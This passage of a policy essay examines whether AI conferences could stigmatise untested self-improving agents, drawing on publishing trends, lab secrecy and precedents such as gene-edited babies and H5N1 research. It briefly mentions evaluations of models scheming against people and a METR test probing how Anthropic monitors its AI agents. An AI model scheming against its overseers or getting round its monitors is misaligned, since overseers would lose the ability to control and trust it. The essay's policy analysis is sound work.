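| Coakley and colleagues | Papers with a company author at five conferences | Share peaked between 2018 and 2021, then fell |
| *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* | Papers with Big Tech funding at top conferences | 11% in 2020, 9% in 2022 |
| *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* | Language papers with a company author | Peak of 36% in 2022 |
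| Stanford HAI | Papers written only by companies among the 100 most cited | 19 in 2022, 6 in 2024 |

Companies still publish often with universities. Google contributed to seven of the 100 most cited papers of 2024, as many as Stanford. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that joint papers have become more common since about 2017 and that Microsoft and Alibaba are among the companies that appear most often.

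Since 2018, company papers have also tended to document their data and experiments more fully than academic papers. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the papers companies still submit may be essentially academic research, done by university-trained researchers on topics that no longer give the company an advantage.

The number of papers a lab published was never a good measure of its importance, however. OpenAI had fewer than 30 papers at NeurIPS 2020, but one of them was the GPT-3 paper.

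### What labs publish and what they hold back

Stanford HAI lists 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies working alone made 87 of them, and universities alone made one. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the models and made it open source for only four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also withheld the size, amount of training data and training time for several of their largest models.

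*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives 13 companies a score out of 100 for how much they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Part of the fall comes from new questions and four newly added companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. But Meta, which released its main model, Llama 4, without a technical report, fell from 60 to 31, and the French company Mistral fell from 55 to 18. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, so a company can disclose much more if it wants to.

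Labs publish more about safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated safety frameworks, which set out how a company will handle dangerous capabilities. According to the index, some frameworks lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. It credits Anthropic with solid tests of whether its models can do AI research on their own or scheme against people. Anthropic also publishes much of its interpretability research, and OpenAI and Google publish results in mathematics and other sciences.

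Labs therefore tell the public a fair amount about what their models do but very little about how to build better ones. A conference that refused general-capability papers would mostly be refusing a kind of paper that the leading American labs no longer submit.

### Companies that still publish their methods

Chinese companies are the main exception. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) notes that Alibaba's Qwen team led a paper that won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2025. The Qwen paper makes large models more stable to train with a small change to attention, the part of a Transformer that relates words to one another. The award committee praised the team for sharing its results when others had become less open.

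DeepSeek also published how it trained R1 in a 2025 paper in *Nature*. The company used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly rewarding the model for correct ones. Eight reviewers examined the paper, and *Nature* called R1 the first major language model to undergo peer review. Asked whether it had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models, DeepSeek replied that it had not copied OpenAI's reasoning examples, although its base model had learned from web pages that might contain AI-written text. It disclosed that the reasoning training cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model.

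OpenAI has never had to answer comparable questions from reviewers about GPT-4. But the R1 paper also described a widely useful recipe for making models more capable, so a strict rule against general-capability research would have kept it out of *Nature*. That would have hurt DeepSeek, which had agreed to independent review, without affecting its more secretive rivals.

DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can run or modify the models. The Stanford researchers still call both companies, along with Meta, "quite opaque". They warn that a company can release its weights and say little about computing power, risks or how people use the model.

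Some companies outside China also publish general methods, or promise to. Nvidia developed Nemotron-Cascade, the training method that won a prize at NeurIPS 2026. LeCun's new company, AMI, says it will publish its findings and much of its code, according to VKTR.

### Whether labs need conferences

The claim that conferences have lost their influence has four parts:

1. Frontier labs don't need conferences to accept their papers.
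2. Their staff don't need to publish.
3. The labs don't depend on research done elsewhere.
4. Colleagues can disapprove only of work they can read.

If all four were true, a conference rule would burden university researchers and have no effect on the labs.

Labs don't need conferences to accept their papers to win customers or attention. GPT-4 became famous without peer review. But companies still come to conferences. Google Research's *Google at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) advertises a booth, demonstrations, talks and workshops. NeurIPS (2025) lists Google among its exhibitors, along with Handshake, which finds experts for AI labs. NeurIPS's *The Thirty-Ninth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2025) announces a careers site that stayed open for two months after the conference, and shows that one of the program chairs worked at Google DeepMind.

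NeurIPS could offer booths and job listings only to companies that say whether they have tested their ability to stop their self-improving systems. This rule would apply even to labs that submit no papers, and it would not require reviewers to identify dangerous ones. The sanction would be mild, because recruiters can also find authors online. NeurIPS could still lose money, and a conference that relies on sponsors would hesitate to offend them. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* warns that sponsorship may shrink anyway, since the largest companies no longer need conferences to get attention.

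Invitations to speak are easier to withhold. In 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product is superintelligence. It has published almost nothing about its methods. That December NeurIPS gave its Test of Time award to a paper he had co-written ten years earlier, and he used part of his talk to discuss superintelligence. Denying him a prize for excellent old work would have been petty. But he accepted it in person, which suggests that he still valued the profession's recognition even though he no longer needed its reviewers.

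### Whether their staff need to publish

A former DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was a "career killer", and ITdaily reports that some people had left over the publishing restrictions. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, gives figures from the data company Zeki. DeepMind's share of the research and advanced engineering hires that Zeki counted in Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. In 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left, and by 2026 about two. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules.

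The rules probably didn't cause many of the recent departures. Five current and former employees gave Nolan other reasons, including money offered by rivals, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Of those who had left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so three in five chose companies that were secretive about their own methods. Most people who leave a frontier lab seem to accept secrecy if the work and pay are good enough.

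The clearest cases of researchers leaving over publishing limits involved work on AI's dangers and drawbacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in 2025, was frustrated by limits on what he could publish and told colleagues that the team risked becoming a "de facto advocacy arm". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that at least one other employee quit over the conflict, and that Cunningham joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI.

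A professional norm weakens if the people who care most about outside opinion leave, because the colleagues who remain will on average care less. DeepMind employees who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab", one former engineer told Nolan. Newer recruits know they are joining a company that sells products.

Conferences have more influence over people who have not joined yet. Labs are growing so fast that many of their researchers are recent arrivals. If a company's staff grows by a rate g in a year, the share who arrived during that year is at least g / (1 + g), even if nobody leaves. Using the average growth rates that Nolan gives for research and engineering staff since 2022:

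| Company | Growth per year | Staff in their first year, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 60% |
| OpenAI | 97% | 49% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 21% |

Growth in the latest year may differ from the average. Many recruits come from other labs, but others come straight from universities, where conference papers help them get noticed. French Tech Journal's *AMI Labs Builds Its Next Research Bench Through Internships* describes three doctoral researchers who joined AMI with publication records and experience at Meta, Google and Nvidia. AMI is unusually open, but other labs also look at what applicants have published.

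A student who spent five years among people who considered reckless work on superintelligence shameful might turn down a job building it, or accept only on certain conditions. The labs could respond by paying more. At current salaries many students would probably take the money, so the norm would have to be strong before the labs lost many good applicants.

### Published research inside closed labs

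Labs do depend on research done elsewhere. Even the short description of GPT-4 refers to two published ideas, the Transformer and learning from human feedback. DeepMind's six-month embargo is further evidence, because a company would have little reason to delay papers its rivals didn't use. Anson Ho's rough guess is that the computing needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year. At that rate, six months of progress would reduce it by a factor of about three (the square root of ten).

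Research also spreads through shared staff. Praas and colleagues observe that many leading authors at NeurIPS 2025 held posts at a university and a major AI lab at the same time. A professor who works at a lab two days a week can carry ideas in both directions without publishing them.

A norm that led university researchers to stop working on self-improving systems would therefore deprive the labs of some ideas, though perhaps not many. The labs can reproduce a good idea with more computing power than any university has, and they employ many of the people who would have had the idea anyway. The loss would be largest for unusual approaches that a company focused on its next product would not try, and whose dangers people understand least.

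### Disapproval without a paper

People can disapprove of a lab without reading its research. The signatories of the November 2026 letter against Anthropic objected to the company's business and its promises. British lawmakers needed no technical paper to accuse Google of breaking its word over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because their complaint was about a missing document. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) explains that Google had promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks. Google released the model in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a company built and tested a model, and published a simplified six-page card three weeks later.

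Colleagues inside a company also know what it is doing. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, an essay by a former researcher, describes a proposal the researcher sent to Demis Hassabis, who then ran the lab, while Google was considering a contract with the Pentagon. Hassabis passed it to policy staff, and nothing came of it before Google signed. According to the essay, the contract had no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The researcher resigned, and thinks the earlier objections may have made the Pentagon more hesitant but could not stop the deal.

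In that case disapproval easily reached the head of a frontier lab and still failed. Outsiders' opinions have to compete with what a company rewards every day. In *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025) interviewed 25 company researchers who publish their work. How they dealt with possible harm to society depended a good deal on their ties to product teams and on a culture that prized innovation and speed. They also lacked tools and support for the task. Staff who never publish don't even have a conference form to prompt them to consider such harm.

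So the fourth part of the argument is false, and the third is false for now. Labs can manage without having papers accepted, and most of their staff can manage without publishing, although both still have some use for conferences. Conferences still have influence over students and over who gets honoured, but this influence is slower and less certain than the power to refuse a paper.

### Whether a rule would drive more work into secrecy

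A company that expected a conference to condemn its research might stop describing it. Outsiders would then know less about how close anyone was to superintelligence. One interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* called models that companies use only internally "a big risk factor, because there's just less information".

Competition had already led the leading American labs to stop publishing most of their research before any conference proposed a rule. Companies that still publish, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, have the most left to withhold. If they stopped, outsiders would lose their best view of how people build very capable models. University researchers who still wanted to work on uncontrolled superintelligence might move to a lab where nobody would ask about it.

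Secrecy also slows the spread of dangerous methods. Suppose ten labs each find ten different methods that make training 5% more efficient. If they publish everything, each lab can use all 100. If they publish nothing, each has only its own ten:

Everything published: 1.05^100 ≈ 131 times as efficient

Nothing published: 1.05^10 ≈ 1.6 times as efficient

The real difference would be far smaller. Labs often discover the same things independently, and people who change jobs take what they know with them. But secrecy still slows each lab down unless labs share everything they learn in some other way.

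Whether that is a good trade depends on where someone expects the danger to come from. Someone who fears a race among dozens of developers should welcome the delay, but someone who expects a single company to lose control of a system nobody else knew about would rather have the papers. Both fears are reasonable, and a conference can't settle the matter by refusing or accepting papers.

Ethics review can avoid making secrecy more attractive. A rule that lets authors publish if they explain how they contained and stopped their system gives them a reason to disclose those things, whereas a ban would give them a reason to keep quiet. This is one of the better arguments for asking questions instead of refusing papers, especially while a ban would most hurt the companies that are most open.

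Outsiders also have better ways to learn what happens inside a lab than waiting for it to publish a paper. California and the European Union have passed laws that require companies to disclose information about the risks of frontier AI. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) cites a test in which Rein, writing for METR, probed the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The labs' conference papers seldom covered anything like this test, even when the labs were most open.

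### When AI systems do the research

Norms affect research through the people who do it, and labs may soon need fewer of them. Nobody can embarrass an AI agent by refusing its paper or leaving it out of a workshop. OpenAI has already produced hundreds of results in its mathematics release with few people doing the work of an author.

Zeki tracks about 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. If AI took over nine-tenths of their work and the companies kept only the people they still needed, about 2,100 would remain. Those people would still decide what the AI should work on, how much computing power it gets and when to stop it. In some ways they would be easier to hold responsible, because each would make larger decisions than a typical researcher does now, and colleagues could know most of them by name.

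But they would be hard to influence, because they would be the people who had chosen to stay, many of them rich, and they would spend their days with others who had made the same choice. A threat to resign would also be much less effective if an AI system could take over the work the next day. At present, a lab that lost a tenth of its researchers over a matter of conscience would have serious trouble replacing them.

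Conferences could partly adapt. NeurIPS already holds authors responsible for everything in a paper, whatever tools they used, so a person who submits an AI system's work on self-improvement has to answer for it. If the research never leaves the company, only the company's managers can be held responsible, and they don't need a conference's approval. A norm would therefore have to take hold while labs still recruit thousands of researchers from a profession that meets every year, which they may do for only a few more years.

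## Research practices that became disreputable, and how to tell

Editors, conference organisers and professional societies have tried to end research practices before, in computing and in the life sciences. Some practices stopped, but in other cases researchers carried on and said less about it. Journals and conferences seldom ended a practice just by refusing papers, and the strongest cases also had the backing of a law or a funder.

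### Shared code at NeurIPS

In 2019 NeurIPS tried to make sharing code normal by telling authors that it would "expect (but not require)" code with accepted papers that tested a new algorithm. Authors also had to fill in a reproducibility checklist, which later became part of the paper checklist, and volunteers signed up to repeat the results of 173 accepted papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of final papers with code rose from less than half in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019.

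The policy can't account for the whole increase. ICML also encouraged authors to share code that year, and 67% of its final papers had it, so the habit was probably spreading anyway. Pineau and colleagues also found no conclusive evidence that the programme improved papers, but reviewers seemed to want the code. When authors supplied it, reviewers said they had looked at it in 2,255 of 5,298 cases. In another 3,881 cases, reviewers said they wished they had been given code.

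NeurIPS made sharing code a norm without refusing any papers for lacking it. Sharing code is easy to recognise, many researchers already approved of it, and it brings authors readers and users. Some company researchers objected that their software was proprietary, yet most company papers had code by the final version. The norm is much weaker where secrecy is profitable. Developers withhold the training code of most notable AI models, and few colleagues think less of them for it.

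### A test image and withdrawn datasets

For more than 50 years engineers tested image-processing software on a 1972 *Playboy* photograph of Lena Forsén, as 404 Media recounts. Critics said a centrefold in textbooks and papers made women feel out of place, and in 2018 the journal *Nature Nanotechnology* stopped considering papers that used it. Forsén later backed a campaign to retire the picture.

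The IEEE, an engineering society that publishes a large share of computing research, issued *New Guidelines for Using the "Lena Image"* (2024) on 1 February. *Oublions Lena* (2024), a French article, quotes a message from the IEEE Computer Society saying that from 1 April, new manuscripts could not include the image. No law backed the ban, and none was needed, because an editor can spot the picture at a glance and authors lose nothing by using a different photograph.

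Withdrawn datasets were harder to get rid of. DukeMTMC consisted of surveillance video from eight cameras on Duke University's campus. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) explains that researchers in several countries used the footage without the consent of the people in it, and that Duke's researchers took it down in June 2019 after press coverage. Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrities' faces, around the same time. The creators of Tiny Images withdrew it after an audit found offensive labels, according to *Automating Ambiguity* (2022).

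In a 20% sample of papers, *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) found 73 uses of DukeMTMC or its derivatives in 2020, and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives, after both datasets had been withdrawn. Multiplying by five suggests roughly 365 and 270 uses that year. These estimates are low because the study could not trace every derivative.

Copies were still available on other websites, and many researchers used derived datasets rather than the originals. *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020) cites a count of more than 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its withdrawal, 116 of them through derived datasets. The creators had also given users little reason to stop. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over", which sounds like a routine cleanup. One of DukeMTMC's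 creators apologised for breaking the rules on research with people, but not through official channels.

*Caring for Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) points out that there was no agreed procedure for withdrawing a dataset. NeurIPS now tells researchers to stop using withdrawn data, and use may have fallen since. Peng and colleagues found 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, while *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four projects using the dataset in December 2022. The two searches used different methods, so the fall may be smaller than it looks.

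A method for building self-improving AI would probably spread as the DukeMTMC dataset did. Once other groups had built on it, a conference could reject the original paper and still receive dozens of others that used the method under another name.

### Transplants from executed prisoners

Surgeons in China used organs from executed prisoners for many years. Prisoners facing execution can't consent freely, so in 2006 the Transplantation Society, the field's international body, said it would not accept research that relied on their organs. In 2011 a group of doctors and ethicists called in *The Lancet* for a boycott of Chinese transplant research until the practice ended.

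Many journals went on publishing studies of organ transplants in China. In 2019 Wendy Rogers, an ethicist in Sydney, and several colleagues examined 445 of these papers from 2000 to 2017, which covered more than 85,000 transplants. They found that 412 did not report whether any organs came from executed prisoners, and only six reported that the donors had consented. Editors retracted or attached warnings to several dozen of the papers. In 2022 the main international society for heart and lung transplantation refused all studies of transplants from human donors in China.

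The Chinese government announced that hospitals would use only voluntary donors from January 2015. Foreign disapproval probably helped, because Chinese surgeons wanted to publish and speak abroad. But critics still dispute whether hospitals have stopped using involuntary donors, and foreign journal editors can't inspect the hospitals to check. For most of the period, authors left out where the organs came from, and reviewers accepted the omission.

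### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The organisers of an international summit had said in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to try this until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within a day or so, and no journal published his manuscript.

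The law also did much to stop researchers from making gene-edited babies. A court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. In the United States, Congress has barred the drug regulator from considering applications for trials that would implant one. Nobody is known to have produced another gene-edited baby since the three born from He's experiment.

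A few American scientists knew beforehand what He was planning. At least one objected, but that did not stop him, and none raised the alarm publicly. The norm is also under new pressure from investors. In 2025 an American company called Preventive announced that it had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. The company says it will not go ahead unless the research supports doing so, but a few years earlier few investors would have wanted to be publicly associated with such a project.

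### The H5N1 experiments

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, found changes that let the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US government's biosecurity advisers recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

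The journals published both papers in full in May and June 2012, while the pause was still in force. The advisers had changed their minds after seeing revised versions, though they split 12 to 6 over Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the paper abroad, and granted him one.

Funders had more effect than the journals did. American health agencies had paid for both projects, and in October 2014 the White House suspended new funding for experiments likely to make flu and two other viruses more dangerous. It lifted the suspension in 2017 and introduced a special review, which later let both teams resume. Their return was unsurprising, because the researchers had never agreed that the work was wrong. Most saw the pause as time to explain the work's benefits and improve safety.

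### Mirror bacteria

Living things build their proteins almost entirely from one of two mirror-image forms of amino acid. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that, with few natural enemies, it could spread through people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to build one and funders not to pay for the work. They thought building one was at least a decade away.

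Some of the scientists who issued the warning had been working towards mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a biologist in Minnesota, gave up such a project after learning about the danger. That makes the warning more persuasive, since she had something to lose by issuing it. Scientists discussed the subject at meetings in California, Paris and Manchester during 2025, and a UNESCO committee recommended a worldwide moratorium.

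Researchers still disagree about where work towards mirror life should stop. Mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs. A mirror ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, would help to manufacture them, but it would also be a step towards a whole mirror cell. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* listed mirror life among the threats it weighs in setting its Doomsday Clock, and noted that governments had no plan for it. Nobody is known to be trying to build a mirror bacterium, but nobody could finish one soon anyway, so the norm against building one has not yet been seriously tested.

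| Practice | Who refused | Law or money behind the refusal | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding code | Nobody, though NeurIPS asked for it | None | About three-quarters of papers shared code |
| Lena image | IEEE, some journals | None | Easily replaced |
| Withdrawn datasets | Their creators, later NeurIPS | Mostly unenforced licences | Hundreds of later uses |
| Organs from executed prisoners | Societies, some journals | Chinese policy from 2015 | Often unreported, and critics doubt that it ended |
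| Gene-edited babies | Scientists, journals, governments | Criminal law in China, no route to approval in the US | No known repeat, but new investment |
| H5N1 experiments | Researchers, then US funders | US grants, Dutch export rules | Paused, published, resumed |
| Mirror bacteria | Researchers able to work on them | No specific ban | No known attempt |

### A recognisable act

It is easy to tell whether a paper contains the Lena image or whether a doctor has implanted an edited embryo. Flu research was harder to judge, and officials argued for years about which experiments made a virus dangerous enough to need special review. Work towards superintelligence is even harder to identify, because nobody can identify the experiment that would create it, and thousands of papers on efficiency or reasoning may bring it closer.

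A smaller part of the work is easier to recognise. Reviewers could usually tell whether a group had released an agent that rewrites its own training code, and whether the group had first tested that people could stop it. A norm about such releases would resemble the rule on the Lena image more than the dispute over flu research.

### Wide prior agreement

When journals refused papers on transplanting prisoners' organs or editing a baby's genes, most scientists in those fields already thought the practices were wrong. NeurIPS's ban on research into deadlier weapons had similar agreement behind it. AI researchers have no such agreement about losing control of AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), written by safety researchers, acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely such a loss of control is.

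Surveys give very different impressions, depending on the question:

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 2,778 authors at leading AI venues | Between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, summer 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI preprints | About 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry |
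| Sandle's report, November 2026 | AI researchers | More than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development |

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked for probabilities in several ways. One version asked about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for that version. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high estimates. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median of around 50% to a similar question, which mostly shows that people who attend such events are unusually worried.

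O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to treating researchers as forecasters. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticises this framing. O'Donovan's team asked researchers to write down the one thing that worried them most, and misuse and misinformation were far more common answers than extinction. Answers about existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI and loss of human agency made up at most about 10% of the total, even if they all came from different people. But someone can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud next year, so this survey and the forecasting survey conflict less than they seem to.

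About 87% of those researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks. Those who considered human-level AI inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk, but also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, which suggests that concern may not lead to restraint. More promisingly, two-thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be accountable for the effects. The survey had a response rate of 7.6%, and its answers are more than two years old.

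The newest result, reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), suggests that opinion has moved, but the questions differ too much to measure how far. People can also want everyone to slow down without thinking that a colleague is doing something shameful. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) now has 1,386 signatories, who still work at the companies they worry about.

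### Control of money or materials

An H5N1 experiment needs a high-security laboratory and usually a public grant, so a few officials could stop most of the work. Implanting an embryo needs a clinic. Frontier labs pay for their own research and run it on the same chips that people use for harmless AI. Public funders could attach conditions to grants for work on self-improving agents, but these would mainly affect universities.

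Governments could do much more, though the US government seems unwilling. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the Trump administration sees slowing down as a threat in itself because it expects China to keep going.

### Low commercial reward

Nobody stood to make a fortune from a mirror bacterium or a more contagious flu virus. Superintelligence research is further from meeting this condition than any of the others. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* explains why the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely even when rival companies ask for one. An AI researcher who gave up a project, as Adamala did, might also give up shares worth millions.

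The case of the embryo-editing companies suggests that money can weaken even a norm backed by criminal law. A rule on testing self-improving agents would restrict companies less, because they could obey it and still sell the product.

### What to measure

A professional norm against a practice exists when researchers disapprove of it and expect their colleagues to disapprove too. Someone who privately objects but believes nobody else does will probably keep quiet. Surveys should therefore describe one specific act, such as releasing a self-improving agent without testing whether people can stop it, and ask respondents whether they would think less of a colleague who did it and whether they expect most of their colleagues would too.

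The thresholds below are judgement calls, but researchers should fix some before they collect data, or any change will look like success:

| Indicator | What would count | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Two-thirds say yes to both questions, twice, including in companies | Growing concern, but about risk more than colleagues' conduct |
| Job refusals | Applicants want clearly higher pay for the work | Individual resignations |
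| Wording in papers | Most authors of such agents report a shutdown test, even where no rule asks | No count |
| Awards | Committees stop honouring untested agents for several years | General-capability work still wins prizes |
| Citations | Authors who cite the work often add a criticism | No sign of this |

Repeating the same survey matters more than running a bigger one. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Adding the two questions about colleagues to a series like that would show how the answers change over time.

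Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports that an Anthropic researcher quit over the rush towards superintelligence, but one departure from a company hiring as fast as Anthropic is weak evidence about the profession. Researchers could measure stigma better by asking graduating students to choose between pairs of imaginary jobs that differ only in pay and in whether the employer tests its self-improving systems. If half of the students would take the job without testing only for 30% more pay, the stigma costs employers about 30% of a salary, whereas if 2% more is enough, there is hardly any stigma.

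A conference gives only a handful of prizes each year, too few to be a reliable indicator by themselves. Talks would provide a larger sample. Citations are the weakest indicator, because researchers often keep citing a paper after a journal has retracted it, sometimes without knowing about the retraction.

### Belief and compliance

Authors may follow a rule only because a conference enforces it. Suppose NeurIPS required a shutdown test, and the share of relevant papers reporting one rose from 10% to 70%. Suppose that among similar preprints whose authors never submit to NeurIPS or any other conference with the rule, the share rose from 10% to 25%:

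Total rise at NeurIPS: 70 − 10 = 60 points

Rise without the rule: 25 − 10 = 15 points

Roughly 45 of the 60 points would then be due to compliance. The other 15 might reflect belief, though some authors could just be copying what they see in NeurIPS papers.

People may also give survey answers they think they ought to give. Researchers can avoid this by showing half of the respondents four unrelated statements and asking only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus "I would think less of a colleague who released an untested self-improving agent." If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 40% agree with the extra one, and no individual has had to admit it. If 70% say yes when asked directly, many of them probably don't mean it.

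Researchers' behavior after a rule ends is the best evidence of whether a norm depends on that rule. NeurIPS unintentionally produced such evidence when it stopped requiring impact statements. Most authors then stopped writing about impact, so most of the earlier writing had been done to comply. A conference with a question about shutdown tests could run this experiment deliberately by making the question optional for a randomly chosen half of its authors. If nearly all of that half still ran and reported the test, the norm would no longer depend on the rule.
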